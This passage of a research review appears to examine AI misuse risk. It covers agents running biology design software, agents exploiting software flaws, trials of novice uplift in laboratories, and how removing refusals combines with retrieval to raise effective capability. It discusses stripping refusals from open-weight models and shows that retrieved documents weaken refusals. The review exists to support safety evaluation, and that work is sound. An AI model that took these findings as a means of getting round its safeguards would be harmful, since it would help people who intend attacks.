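The second part tested whether agents could run two programs that the researchers had already installed. The agent had to reproduce a published calculation to within 0.01 with one program and produce a design that passed some basic checks with the other. Each agent made ten attempts at each version of a task, with prompts that gave different amounts of biological detail.

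Many of the models that attempted the calculation succeeded most of the time, though few were perfectly reliable. Results on the design task were more mixed. On its easier version, the best open-weight models were about as reliable as the closed ones, but Lee and colleagues warn that the task was too basic to reveal differences in more advanced design skills.

The agents usually had a sensible plan but then made a single mistake, often in handling data. Some took all their input from one source when they needed two. Others submitted their output even though it showed that something was wrong. One model often abandoned the design program because it assumed the computer couldn't run the program, although its instructions said otherwise. Most of these mistakes involve setting inputs or checking results, which a tool can't do for the model.

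Adding more biological detail to the prompt did not reliably help the agents, and they did worse with it on one version of the design task. The researchers suspect that the extra detail shifted the agents' attention from one data source to another. Even a user who understands the biology may therefore not know what to tell an agent.

Two of the closed models refused most of the more sensitive tasks or had them blocked by filters, so their low scores there are weak evidence of their ability. The open-weight models rarely refused, so their scores are closer to what refusal-free versions could achieve, as long as removing refusals doesn't damage the models.

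Lee and colleagues conclude that agents can manage the first steps of using this software, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. They do not conclude that the designs would work, because they tested none in a laboratory and did not ask the agents to carry out a full design process. They also had no comparison group of people using the software without an agent, so the study can't measure uplift. They think their single-prompt tests probably underestimate the risk, because a person watching the agent could correct small mistakes. But installing the software beforehand made the tasks easier.

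### Finding software flaws with and without a description

In cybersecurity, an agent can carry out a whole task on computers, with no laboratory work. The field is also a clear example of how much a short document can help an agent with tools.

Public databases often publish descriptions of software security flaws, usually without full instructions for exploiting them. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 15 known flaws in isolated copies of the affected software. With the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws at least once in five attempts, and succeeded in 40% of individual attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one flaw (7%).

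GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models had the same descriptions and tools but never succeeded. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but exploited only one of them. The descriptions helped a lot only when the model could already do much of the remaining work.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *xOffense* (2025) reports that the same group later tested teams of GPT-4 agents on 14 flaws without giving them descriptions. The teams succeeded on 18% in a single attempt and 42% within five. *CVE-Bench* (2025), a larger test of web application flaws, reported success rates of up to 13% without descriptions and 25% with them. A later table in *CyberEvolver* (2026) gives lower figures for that test, 10% and 12.5%. The same table lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 90% in February 2026, without descriptions or access to the source code.

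The rise from about 10% to 90% is not a controlled comparison, because the agent designs differed and OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks. The flaws had also been public for at least 11 months when OpenAI reported its result, so the model may already have learned parts of some of their descriptions in training.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports a harder test in which seven models looked for flaws in the core of Windows without descriptions of those flaws. In the main evaluation, they found 58 of 228 flaws that Microsoft later fixed, as well as some previously unknown ones. The four models with known training cutoffs showed no clear difference in performance between flaws fixed before those dates and flaws fixed after. This suggests that the models weren't simply recalling published fixes, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule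 that out.

The models also tended to find different flaws. Only 16 of the 70 distinct defects in the main evaluation were found by more than one model. In one case, a single model found a flaw that the other six missed, though all six had examined the faulty code early in their search. All seven had the same information, so the difference was in what they detected.

### How far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity

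The open-weight models that failed in 2024 are also long out of date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on longer exercises in simulated networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that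 was not at the frontier, so the headline range somewhat understates how far behind it is.

AISI regards the long exercises as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. They also don't show whether a model stopped because it lacked a particular cyber skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success was easier than it would be in many real networks. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. It also warns against applying the result to other fields, such as biology.

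Safeguards hardly affected these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally, but the open-weight models failed mostly because they lacked ability, which removing refusals would not fix. The models were also cheap to run. A long attempt at the network exercise cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Open-weight models have since improved. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same exercise on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven.

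## What people gain beyond ordinary search

Search can give a model text it never learned, but if that text is online, the user can search for it too, and the model may add very little. O'Brien and colleagues raise this objection about filtered models, and it applies equally to refusal-free ones.

Some early tests seemed to support the objection. RAND (2024) had teams plan fictional biological attacks with and without a language model, and found that the models' answers largely matched what was already on the internet. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, teams with a model did not write significantly more viable plans than teams without one. The review also describes a test by OpenAI with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet alone. Both tests used models that are now very old.

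The usual reply is that finding a page is only part of the work. With only a search engine, the clockmaker whose clock runs slow in summer has to guess that heat is the cause, compare several alloys and work out the daily loss herself. A model could save her time, explain thermal expansion, combine the sources and correct her mistakes. SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting makes this argument about biology in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, where he sees a large difference between getting all the information in one answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

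But a model can also do harm. If it confidently recommends the wrong alloy, the clockmaker may spend a month making a useless rod, a mistake she might have avoided by reading the page herself. To find out which effect is larger, researchers compare people who have the internet and a model with people who have only the internet. The difference between the two groups is the model's uplift.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

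METR (2026) recounts that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modeled a virology workflow. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged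 the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%).

A one-person difference is no evidence that the models made people perform worse, and weak evidence that they didn't help. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

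Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that people with AI models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people could do a task with the internet alone, 28% could do it with an AI model, but the true figure might be anywhere from 15% to 52%. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. Active Site, which ran the trial, interprets the results in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as some assurance that the effect was not large.

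The clearest benefit was in growing cells. In the model group, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, but leaving out people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

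The model group also got further through tasks that they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

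A large uplift in laboratory skill would raise the risk of an outbreak by a smaller factor, because an attack needs much more than laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Biology tasks on a computer

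Novices gained far more when they only had to answer questions or write code. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from other fields, such as English and psychology, answered the written questions, alternating between having models and only the internet. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds, did the coding and design tasks, each either with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

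The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| Task | Time allowed | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 1.5 hours per question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours per question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A biological coding task | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A long virology design task | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which somewhat overstates the change in accuracy. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or 18% accuracy. Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate, but they were still wrong more than 80% of the time.

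Novices with models outscored experts, who could use the internet but not models, on three of the four sets of questions for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The novices scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on virology, and 41.3% to 31.0% on pathogens. Experts scored higher on molecular biology methods, by 32.5% to 25.3%. The comparison favours the novices, though, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30.

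The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. A novice who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one, or ask the model a worse question than the original. An exception was a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

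If models just saved time, people with only the internet should have gradually caught up. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for a best guess every 30 minutes. The model group's scores improved on most tasks, but the internet group's hardly rose, so more time with a search engine was apparently not enough to catch up.

It is harder to tell what the models contributed instead. Zhang and colleagues used language models to analyse what participants wrote, and found that the share of responses with signs of major error correction was 37 percentage points higher among people with models, though the size of the effect is very uncertain (the interval runs from 6 to 67 points). But only 12% of participants rated detecting errors as the most useful kind of help, while 35% chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information.

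The long design task is the best evidence for the objection. The researchers gave every participant the paper the task was based on, and people with models did no better than the others. Once novices had the right document, a model that could explain it and check their work apparently added nothing. But only about 15 people did this task, the models did not automatically receive the paper, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. A fairer test would put the paper in the model's context.

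### Why the two trials differ

The participants' backgrounds probably don't explain the difference. Half of the people in the laboratory trial came from biological fields, yet they gained less than the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions, who had mostly studied the humanities and social sciences.

The form of the tasks probably mattered more. An expert writes a test question in the correct technical terms and includes the information needed to answer it, so a novice can copy it into a model. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. "Which alloy would reduce a daily loss of five seconds in a warm room?" is a much easier question for a model than "Why is my clock slow?" Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask next or how to recognise an incomplete answer.

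*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* proposes that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but they could check this only for growing cells, and everyone in their trial was nearly a novice.

Bad advice also held people back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from one of the core tasks, molecular cloning. Participants start this task by choosing materials and a method, which requires only a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task. This made it look as if nearly everyone could plan the work but few had the practical skill to do it.

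The notebooks showed, however, that many of the 56 people had ordered several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate in the practical stage was therefore as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), instead of 12 out of 56 (21%).

If all 60 people who ordered materials had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Better planning advice would not have removed every obstacle, since 17 people failed despite having a workable plan. Molecular cloning was also the only task on which the model group had a lower success rate than the internet group, which would be expected if the models' mistakes caused some of the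 failures.

These results all come from mid-2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. The trial's estimate of 1.4 is therefore probably too low for current models, although correct advice on a computer may not lead to success in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst case, partly because someone could connect a model to specialised tools.

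### Trials in which the model could search

Neither trial shows how much retrieval contributed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with models could request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web, but they also had the other models. The researchers did not compare them with people who had only ordinary models. Hong and colleagues also gave the model group everything at once.

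*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an earlier trial in which Meta included retrieval. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a collection of hundreds of scientific papers, and tools for running code. Experts scored the plans, and Meta found no significant uplift. Llama 3 is weak by current standards, so the result is mostly of historical interest. The trial also didn't test retrieval separately from the rest of the system, so the documents may have been useless, or misleading answers from the model may have offset their benefit.

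*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which novices had either an AI system with internet access or the internet alone. The pilot had about ten participants, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

No published trial isolates the benefit of retrieval in a refusal-free model. Such a trial would need at least three groups, all with internet access. The first would have no model, the second would have a refusal-free model that can't search, and the third would have the same model with search. Without the second group, researchers couldn't separate the benefit of the search tool from the benefit of the model.

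Even in this design, people in the middle group could retrieve documents by hand, finding a page themselves and pasting it into the model. Forbidding this would make the test unrealistic, but if it is allowed, the trial measures only what automatic search adds for a person who can already search, such as speed and better queries. A model tested alone has nobody to find documents for it, so the gains from browsing in tests of models, such as the 8.4 points that gpt-oss-120b gained on specialist know-how, are probably larger than what a search tool would add for a capable user.

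Refusals probably had a limited effect on the results of these trials. The laboratory trial had no safety classifiers, and in Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Refusal-free versions of the same models might have helped a little more, but most of the remaining failures seem to have come from wrong answers and from people's difficulty using correct ones.

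The internet-only group is also becoming less realistic, because search engines now show AI summaries above their results and both teams had to block or avoid them. For many people, ordinary search already includes a language model, which affects any estimate of the marginal risk of another one.

### Whether practical skill can be written down

Retrieval can only find what someone has recorded. Tacit knowledge is practical skill and judgement that written sources don't fully convey, and researchers disagree about how much the lack of it would hinder a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

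Some consider tacit knowledge the main barrier to developing biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who conducted an oral history of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, argues in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that access to materials and technology does not determine whether a programme succeeds. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology with plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) adds that many small decisions never appear in a paper's methods section. Written procedures also need adapting to local equipment and conditions that the writer couldn't have known about.

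Brent and McKelvey (2025), however, argue in RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They think that much of this knowledge can be divided into elements that a model can explain in words. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to document difficult biological work. In SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a former research biologist similarly reports that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into a usable form.

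For example, an experienced clockmaker can hear that a pendulum clock is "out of beat", meaning its ticks are unevenly spaced and it may soon stop. A model could tell a beginner to listen for a longer gap on one side, adjust the clock slightly, and listen again, even though this seems like a skill that only practice can teach. A phone app could also measure the gap. The beginner would still need some practice to make the small adjustment, but much less than if she had to discover the whole procedure herself.

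The Norwegian case is weaker evidence than it first appears. It shows that someone without formal training could do the task, but not how many others tried and failed. Making explosives is also different from growing organisms, and the case dates from 2011, long before useful language models. If written sources were enough for him, the case supports the search objection as much as it supports the claim that AI is dangerous. Brent and McKelvey's argument shows that models add to the risk only if models convey practical skill better than existing documents do.

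The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Growing cells is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to do it without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to succeed. On the other hand, the participants' preference for YouTube suggests that they learned some skills better by watching than by reading. Videos are records too, but a system that retrieves only text would miss what they show.

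The failures in molecular cloning are also open to both interpretations. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many failures that had looked practical came from wrong plans rather than poor manual skill. But more than half of the people with workable plans still failed. Some may have lacked skill, and others may have received bad advice about the practical work too.

If some of the missing skill is unwritten, better search won't supply it. Tests of gpt-oss-120b are consistent with this, since browsing helped least with finding errors in unpublished procedures. A model could still help by looking at photographs of a person's work and suggesting changes, as a teacher would. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more were no more successful at growing cells. Newer models may interpret such images better, but no laboratory trial of this size has yet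 tested them with novices.

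## Whether unlocking and adding capability should still be assessed separately

Trials with people take months and are rare, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights relies mostly on tests of the model. The developer can measure the effect of removing refusals separately from the effect of adding documents and tools, or test everything together. A combined test better shows whether a release is dangerous, but the developer still needs separate measurements to work out where the danger comes from and what could reduce it.

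### The case for a combined test

Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can remove its refusals, connect it to a search engine and add specialised software, and will benefit from all three at once. Retrieval requires no training, so anyone capable of removing refusals can probably set it up too.

Testing the weights alone can badly understate what a refusal-free model can do with retrieval and tools. In the *Crucible* chemistry tests, the best model's score more than doubled with tools. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored close to chance on questions about biology papers, but nearly matched the unfiltered model once they had the abstracts.

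Tools may also matter more in combination than individually. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, raises the possibility that agents will coordinate several biological tools across a whole project, from planning experiments to automating laboratory work. The Forum expects this to bring both scientific benefits and new risks. Testing the model and each tool separately would not measure the ability to coordinate them. Evidence of that ability is still early. Lee and colleagues found that agents could manage their first interactions with such tools, and recommend targeted tests of whether agents can design things with them.

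### Why the credit depends on the order

It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from unlocking and how much from retrieval. The model in the earlier example complies with 5% of requests and answers 60% of those correctly, so its effective capability (compliance times accuracy) is 3%. Removing the refusals raises compliance to 100%, and connecting a retrieval system raises accuracy to 75%. Together, these changes raise effective capability to 75%, a gain of 72 percentage points.

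If the person removes the refusals first, effective capability rises from 3% to 60%, and retrieval then raises it to 75%. Unlocking gets credit for 57 points and retrieval for 15. If the person connects retrieval first, effective capability rises only from 3% to 3.75%, because the model still refuses nearly everything. Removing the refusals then raises it to 75%, so retrieval gets credit for 0.75 points and unlocking for 71.25. Retrieval gets 20 times as much credit when it is added second, even though the final system is the same.

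This happens because compliance and accuracy multiply:

total gain = ΔC·A + C·ΔA + ΔC·ΔA

C and A are the original compliance and accuracy, and ΔC and ΔA are the increases in each. In the example, the first term is the 57 points that unlocking alone would add, the second is the 0.75 points that retrieval alone would add, and the third is the 14.25 points that appear only when someone makes both changes. Whichever change comes second gets the credit for those 14.25 points. Splitting them evenly would give unlocking about 64 points and retrieval about 8, but nothing about the model makes an even split more correct than any other.

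Choosing the order that matches the decision is more useful. If a company is considering adding web search to a closed model, the refusals will stay in place, and search adds 0.75 points as long as they hold. A developer who publishes weights should expect someone to remove the refusals, so for that developer retrieval adds 15 points.

The order matters less for models that refuse less. If the model in the example initially complied with 50% of requests, retrieval would add 7.5 points if it came before unlocking and 15 if it came after. A model that already answers everything, as GLM-5.2 did in SaferAI's tests, has nothing to unlock, so retrieval adds 15 points in either order.

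Separate assessments can also miss a danger. Suppose a developer considers a model with an effective capability of 70% or more too dangerous to release. The model without refusals scores 60%, and the original model with retrieval scores 3.75%. Both would pass separately, but a model with both changes scores 75%. This is probably the best argument for basing a release decision on the combined system.

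### How retrieved text affects refusals

In the example, retrieval changes only accuracy, but retrieved text can also change how often a safety-trained model refuses. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy found in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) that relevant web pages tended to make models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tried to separate the possible causes. They asked five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles. They chose the articles themselves, so search quality could not affect the results. The table gives the range of scores across the five models. A model scored only if it gave the expected answer, so refusals and mistakes both lowered the score.

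| Articles supplied | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 26.0% |
| Including one with the answer | 41.0% | 90.7% |
| On the same subject, without the answer | 4.3% | 18.8% |
| On unrelated subjects | 0.3% | 3.2% |

All five models scored far higher when an article contained the answer. Articles on the same subject that lacked the answer lowered the scores of three models and slightly raised those of the other two. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also used automated judges to decide which responses were unsafe. Every model gave unsafe responses most often when an article contained the answer. When the articles were related but lacked the answer, two models gave more unsafe responses than they did without documents, and the other three gave about as many or fewer. The effect of retrieved text on safety therefore depends on both the text and the model.

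The researchers distinguish between a model that is unwilling to answer and one that can't find the answer in its documents. Both may decline, but only unwillingness is a safeguard. The very low scores with unrelated articles probably come mostly from models that couldn't find the answer. A tester who counted every such response as a safety refusal would conclude that irrelevant documents make a model safer, but the apparent protection would disappear once someone supplied a better document.

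Refusals still seemed to block some answers even when the information was available. When given a document containing the answer, the five models answered 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly, but Llama 3.1 and Phi-4 answered only about 41% of harmful ones correctly. The comparison is rough because the harmless questions came from a different test. Two of the other three models scored higher on the harmful questions than on the harmless ones.

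If retrieval in the earlier example also raised compliance from 5% to 10%, effective capability with refusals in place would be 7.5%. Retrieval added before refusals were removed would then contribute 4.5 points, six times the original figure. A tester who multiplied compliance measured without documents by accuracy measured with them would miss the rise in compliance. Putting the same questions to the complete system and counting correct answers is safer. The problem mostly disappears for a fully refusal-free model, because it has no refusals for the documents to weaken, though it may still decline when it can't find an answer.

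### What a combined score hides

A published model's weights don't change, so a test of the weights alone stays valid for as long as people use the model. A test with web search goes out of date because its result also depends on what people have published and whether the search finds it. If a clock manufacturer puts 50 years of pendulum measurements online, every model with a search engine can use them immediately. A combined score would go up, but it wouldn't show whether the model, the search engine or the available information had improved.

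The gain from retrieval also varies too much between models for a developer to measure it once and apply it to every release. Searching the fusion literature raised Gemma 4's score by about 14 points but GPT-5.4's by only about one.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* makes a related argument for assessing the two separately. A model's capability limits how much it could help a terrorist, while its safeguards and disposition determine what it will share. In a pilot test, almost a third of models' responses to requests for help preparing terrorist activity were meaningfully useful despite the safeguards. The distinction is sound, but retrieval and tools can raise the capability limit after release, so a developer can't measure that limit once from the weights and treat it as fixed.

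Refusals also matter more for some users than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many people lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, although highly motivated attackers are a concern. Developers therefore need to test the original version to account for refusals that still stop casual users, and the refusal-free version to help predict what a determined attacker could do.

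Distinguishing refusal from ignorance also matters when a model fails to help a legitimate user. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher asking several models about a method for removing human cells from clinical samples before genetic analysis. All the models had the same tools for finding and reading papers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four unmodified open-weight models answered. The researcher, an expert on the subject, gave two of the open-weight models' answers 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. One question scored by one judge is poor evidence about which model is best. But a test that combined willingness to answer with knowledge would give Opus 5.5 zero, which could look like a lack of knowledge.

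Some organisations already measure refusals separately. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including when users try common ways of getting around the refusals. The index is useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but much less useful for predicting what an open-weight model can do once someone has removed its refusals.

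### A grid of tests

Developers can get both kinds of information by testing the same model with refusals present or removed, with tools off or on, and with or without further training on the subject of the test. Together, these options make eight configurations.

The clearest comparisons change one setting and keep the others fixed. These four are especially useful for a release decision:

| What changes | What stays fixed | What the developer learns |
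|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | Tools off, no retraining | How much knowledge the refusals hold back |
| Tools turned on | Refusals removed, no retraining | How much a user could add without training the model |
| Tools turned on | Refusals present, no retraining | Whether retrieved text weakens the refusals |
| Model retrained | Refusals removed, tools on | How much more a skilled attacker could add |

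If removing refusals makes a large difference, the safety of the release depends on a safeguard that users can remove. If tools then add a lot, filtering the training data may give little protection, because users can retrieve much of what the filter removed. If turning on tools changes the model's refusals, this matters mainly for hosted versions of the model and for people who leave its safeguards in place. If retraining adds almost nothing to a refusal-free model with tools, people who can't train models are nearly as great a concern as those who can.

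Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b in roughly this way, treating disabling refusals and maximising capability in a field as two separate kinds of malicious training. However, their version with browsing seems to have had further training in using a browser, so it doesn't exactly match any configuration in the grid. The missing test is of a refusal-free model with tools and no further training, the configuration that requires the least expertise from an attacker.

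Running the full grid on every subject could be expensive. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measurements of safety, collected 62,808 responses from only six models. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), Mougan, Lahav and colleagues consider how regulators can manage risks without holding back innovation. According to a European Commission summary, part of their approach is for testers to check whether a less demanding evaluation would be about as informative, and then weigh what they would learn against the burden of the test.

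Following that advice, a developer could start with the strongest configuration, with refusals removed, tools on and the model retrained. If this system scored far below the level of concern, testing the other seven configurations would be unlikely to change the decision. If it scored high, the developer could test the others to find out why. But a low score would be reassuring only if the testers had made a serious effort, because clumsy retraining or a weak search engine would also lower it.

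The questions also have to be hard enough. If a model answers 97% correctly without tools, tools can add at most three percentage points, even if they would help much more on harder work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter more for real risks, so a grid of only older, easier questions could miss the most important differences.

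The scores in the grid measure what a system can do, and a person using it may do worse. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often scored higher than novices using them. A grid can therefore help developers decide which systems to include in a trial with people, but it can't replace the trial.

### What developers and governments ask for

In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models ran rigorous safety evaluations. A RAND review by Paskov and colleagues, published in May 2026, suggests little improvement, since only one of 37 model families met all four of the evaluation approaches they proposed. They argue that current testing practices were largely designed for closed models and don't account for the distinct risks of open ones.

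Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful uses. They worry that without common standards, testers will miss dangerous abilities and developers will have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on weak tests. The tests they call for involve tampering with the model itself, and a developer could run them all thoroughly without connecting the model to a search engine. A standard for open-weight models would therefore also need to require tests with tools.

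In the European Union, the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice is meant to help providers comply. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Beyond the Binary* (2025), the Code recommends core technical safety measures before release for both open and closed models. Open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, so the Code's advice for them emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Documentation could help a company that builds a product on the model, but it won't stop someone who intends to cause harm.

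The United States also relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*, a reprint of the Combating Terrorism Center's article, describes an executive order of June 2, 2026 that directed federal agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The order also called for a classified process for testing advanced cyber capabilities. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has agreements with the major AI laboratories to test models before deployment for uses in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

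The review programme apparently excludes open-weight models, as MacCarthy notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). If so, it leaves out the models whose developers have the least control after release. CAISI does test some open-weight models, and assessed Kimi K3's cyber abilities jointly with the UK AI Security Institute. But outsiders can't easily check whether classified tests cover the combinations of tools an attacker might use.

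### Which controls act on which part

Separate measurements are especially useful for choosing controls, because a control that limits the knowledge stored in a model may have no effect on what the model can look up.

| Control | What it limits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | What a model is willing to answer | When users remove them from an open-weight model |
| Data filtering | What a model can recall from its weights | When users supply the missing documents |
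| Limits on access to sensitive datasets | What people can retrieve or use for training | When the data is already public |
| Oversight by search providers | What people can find through those providers | When the documents are in a local collection |
| Screening of physical materials | What people can make with the information | When the harm requires no materials, as in a cyberattack |

Data filtering happens before training, so it can protect future models but not those already released. If a grid of tests showed that a refusal-free model knew a great deal without tools and that tools added little, filtering its successor's training data could be worthwhile. If the model knew little but did well with ordinary public documents, better filtering would help much less. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking stopped models from using supplied documents, but later training easily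 undid it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open problem that no safeguard resists both tools and tampering.

Limits on data access work differently because nobody can search or further train a model on a dataset they can't obtain. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that much of the biological data and many of the tools from drug and biotechnology companies are proprietary, so access is already restricted. Open tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes, are more of a concern, but scientists need them. In a RAND interview, Steph Guerra recommends managed access for legitimate users instead of a blanket ban, and points to existing systems for sharing human genome data. Managed access only works for data that isn't already freely available, so it has to begin before publication.

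A company that runs a model or a search service can watch for misuse as it happens. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, partly because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. A search provider could in principle look for suspicious queries, even when they come from a refusal-free model running on someone's own computer. It could not see searches of a local collection, which never reach it.

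Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies instead of running them at home, and these companies could monitor use. The article that Homeland Security Newswire reprinted suggests extending safety obligations to these hosts. The UK AI Security Institute also sees some value in releasing filters with a model, even though users can easily disable them.

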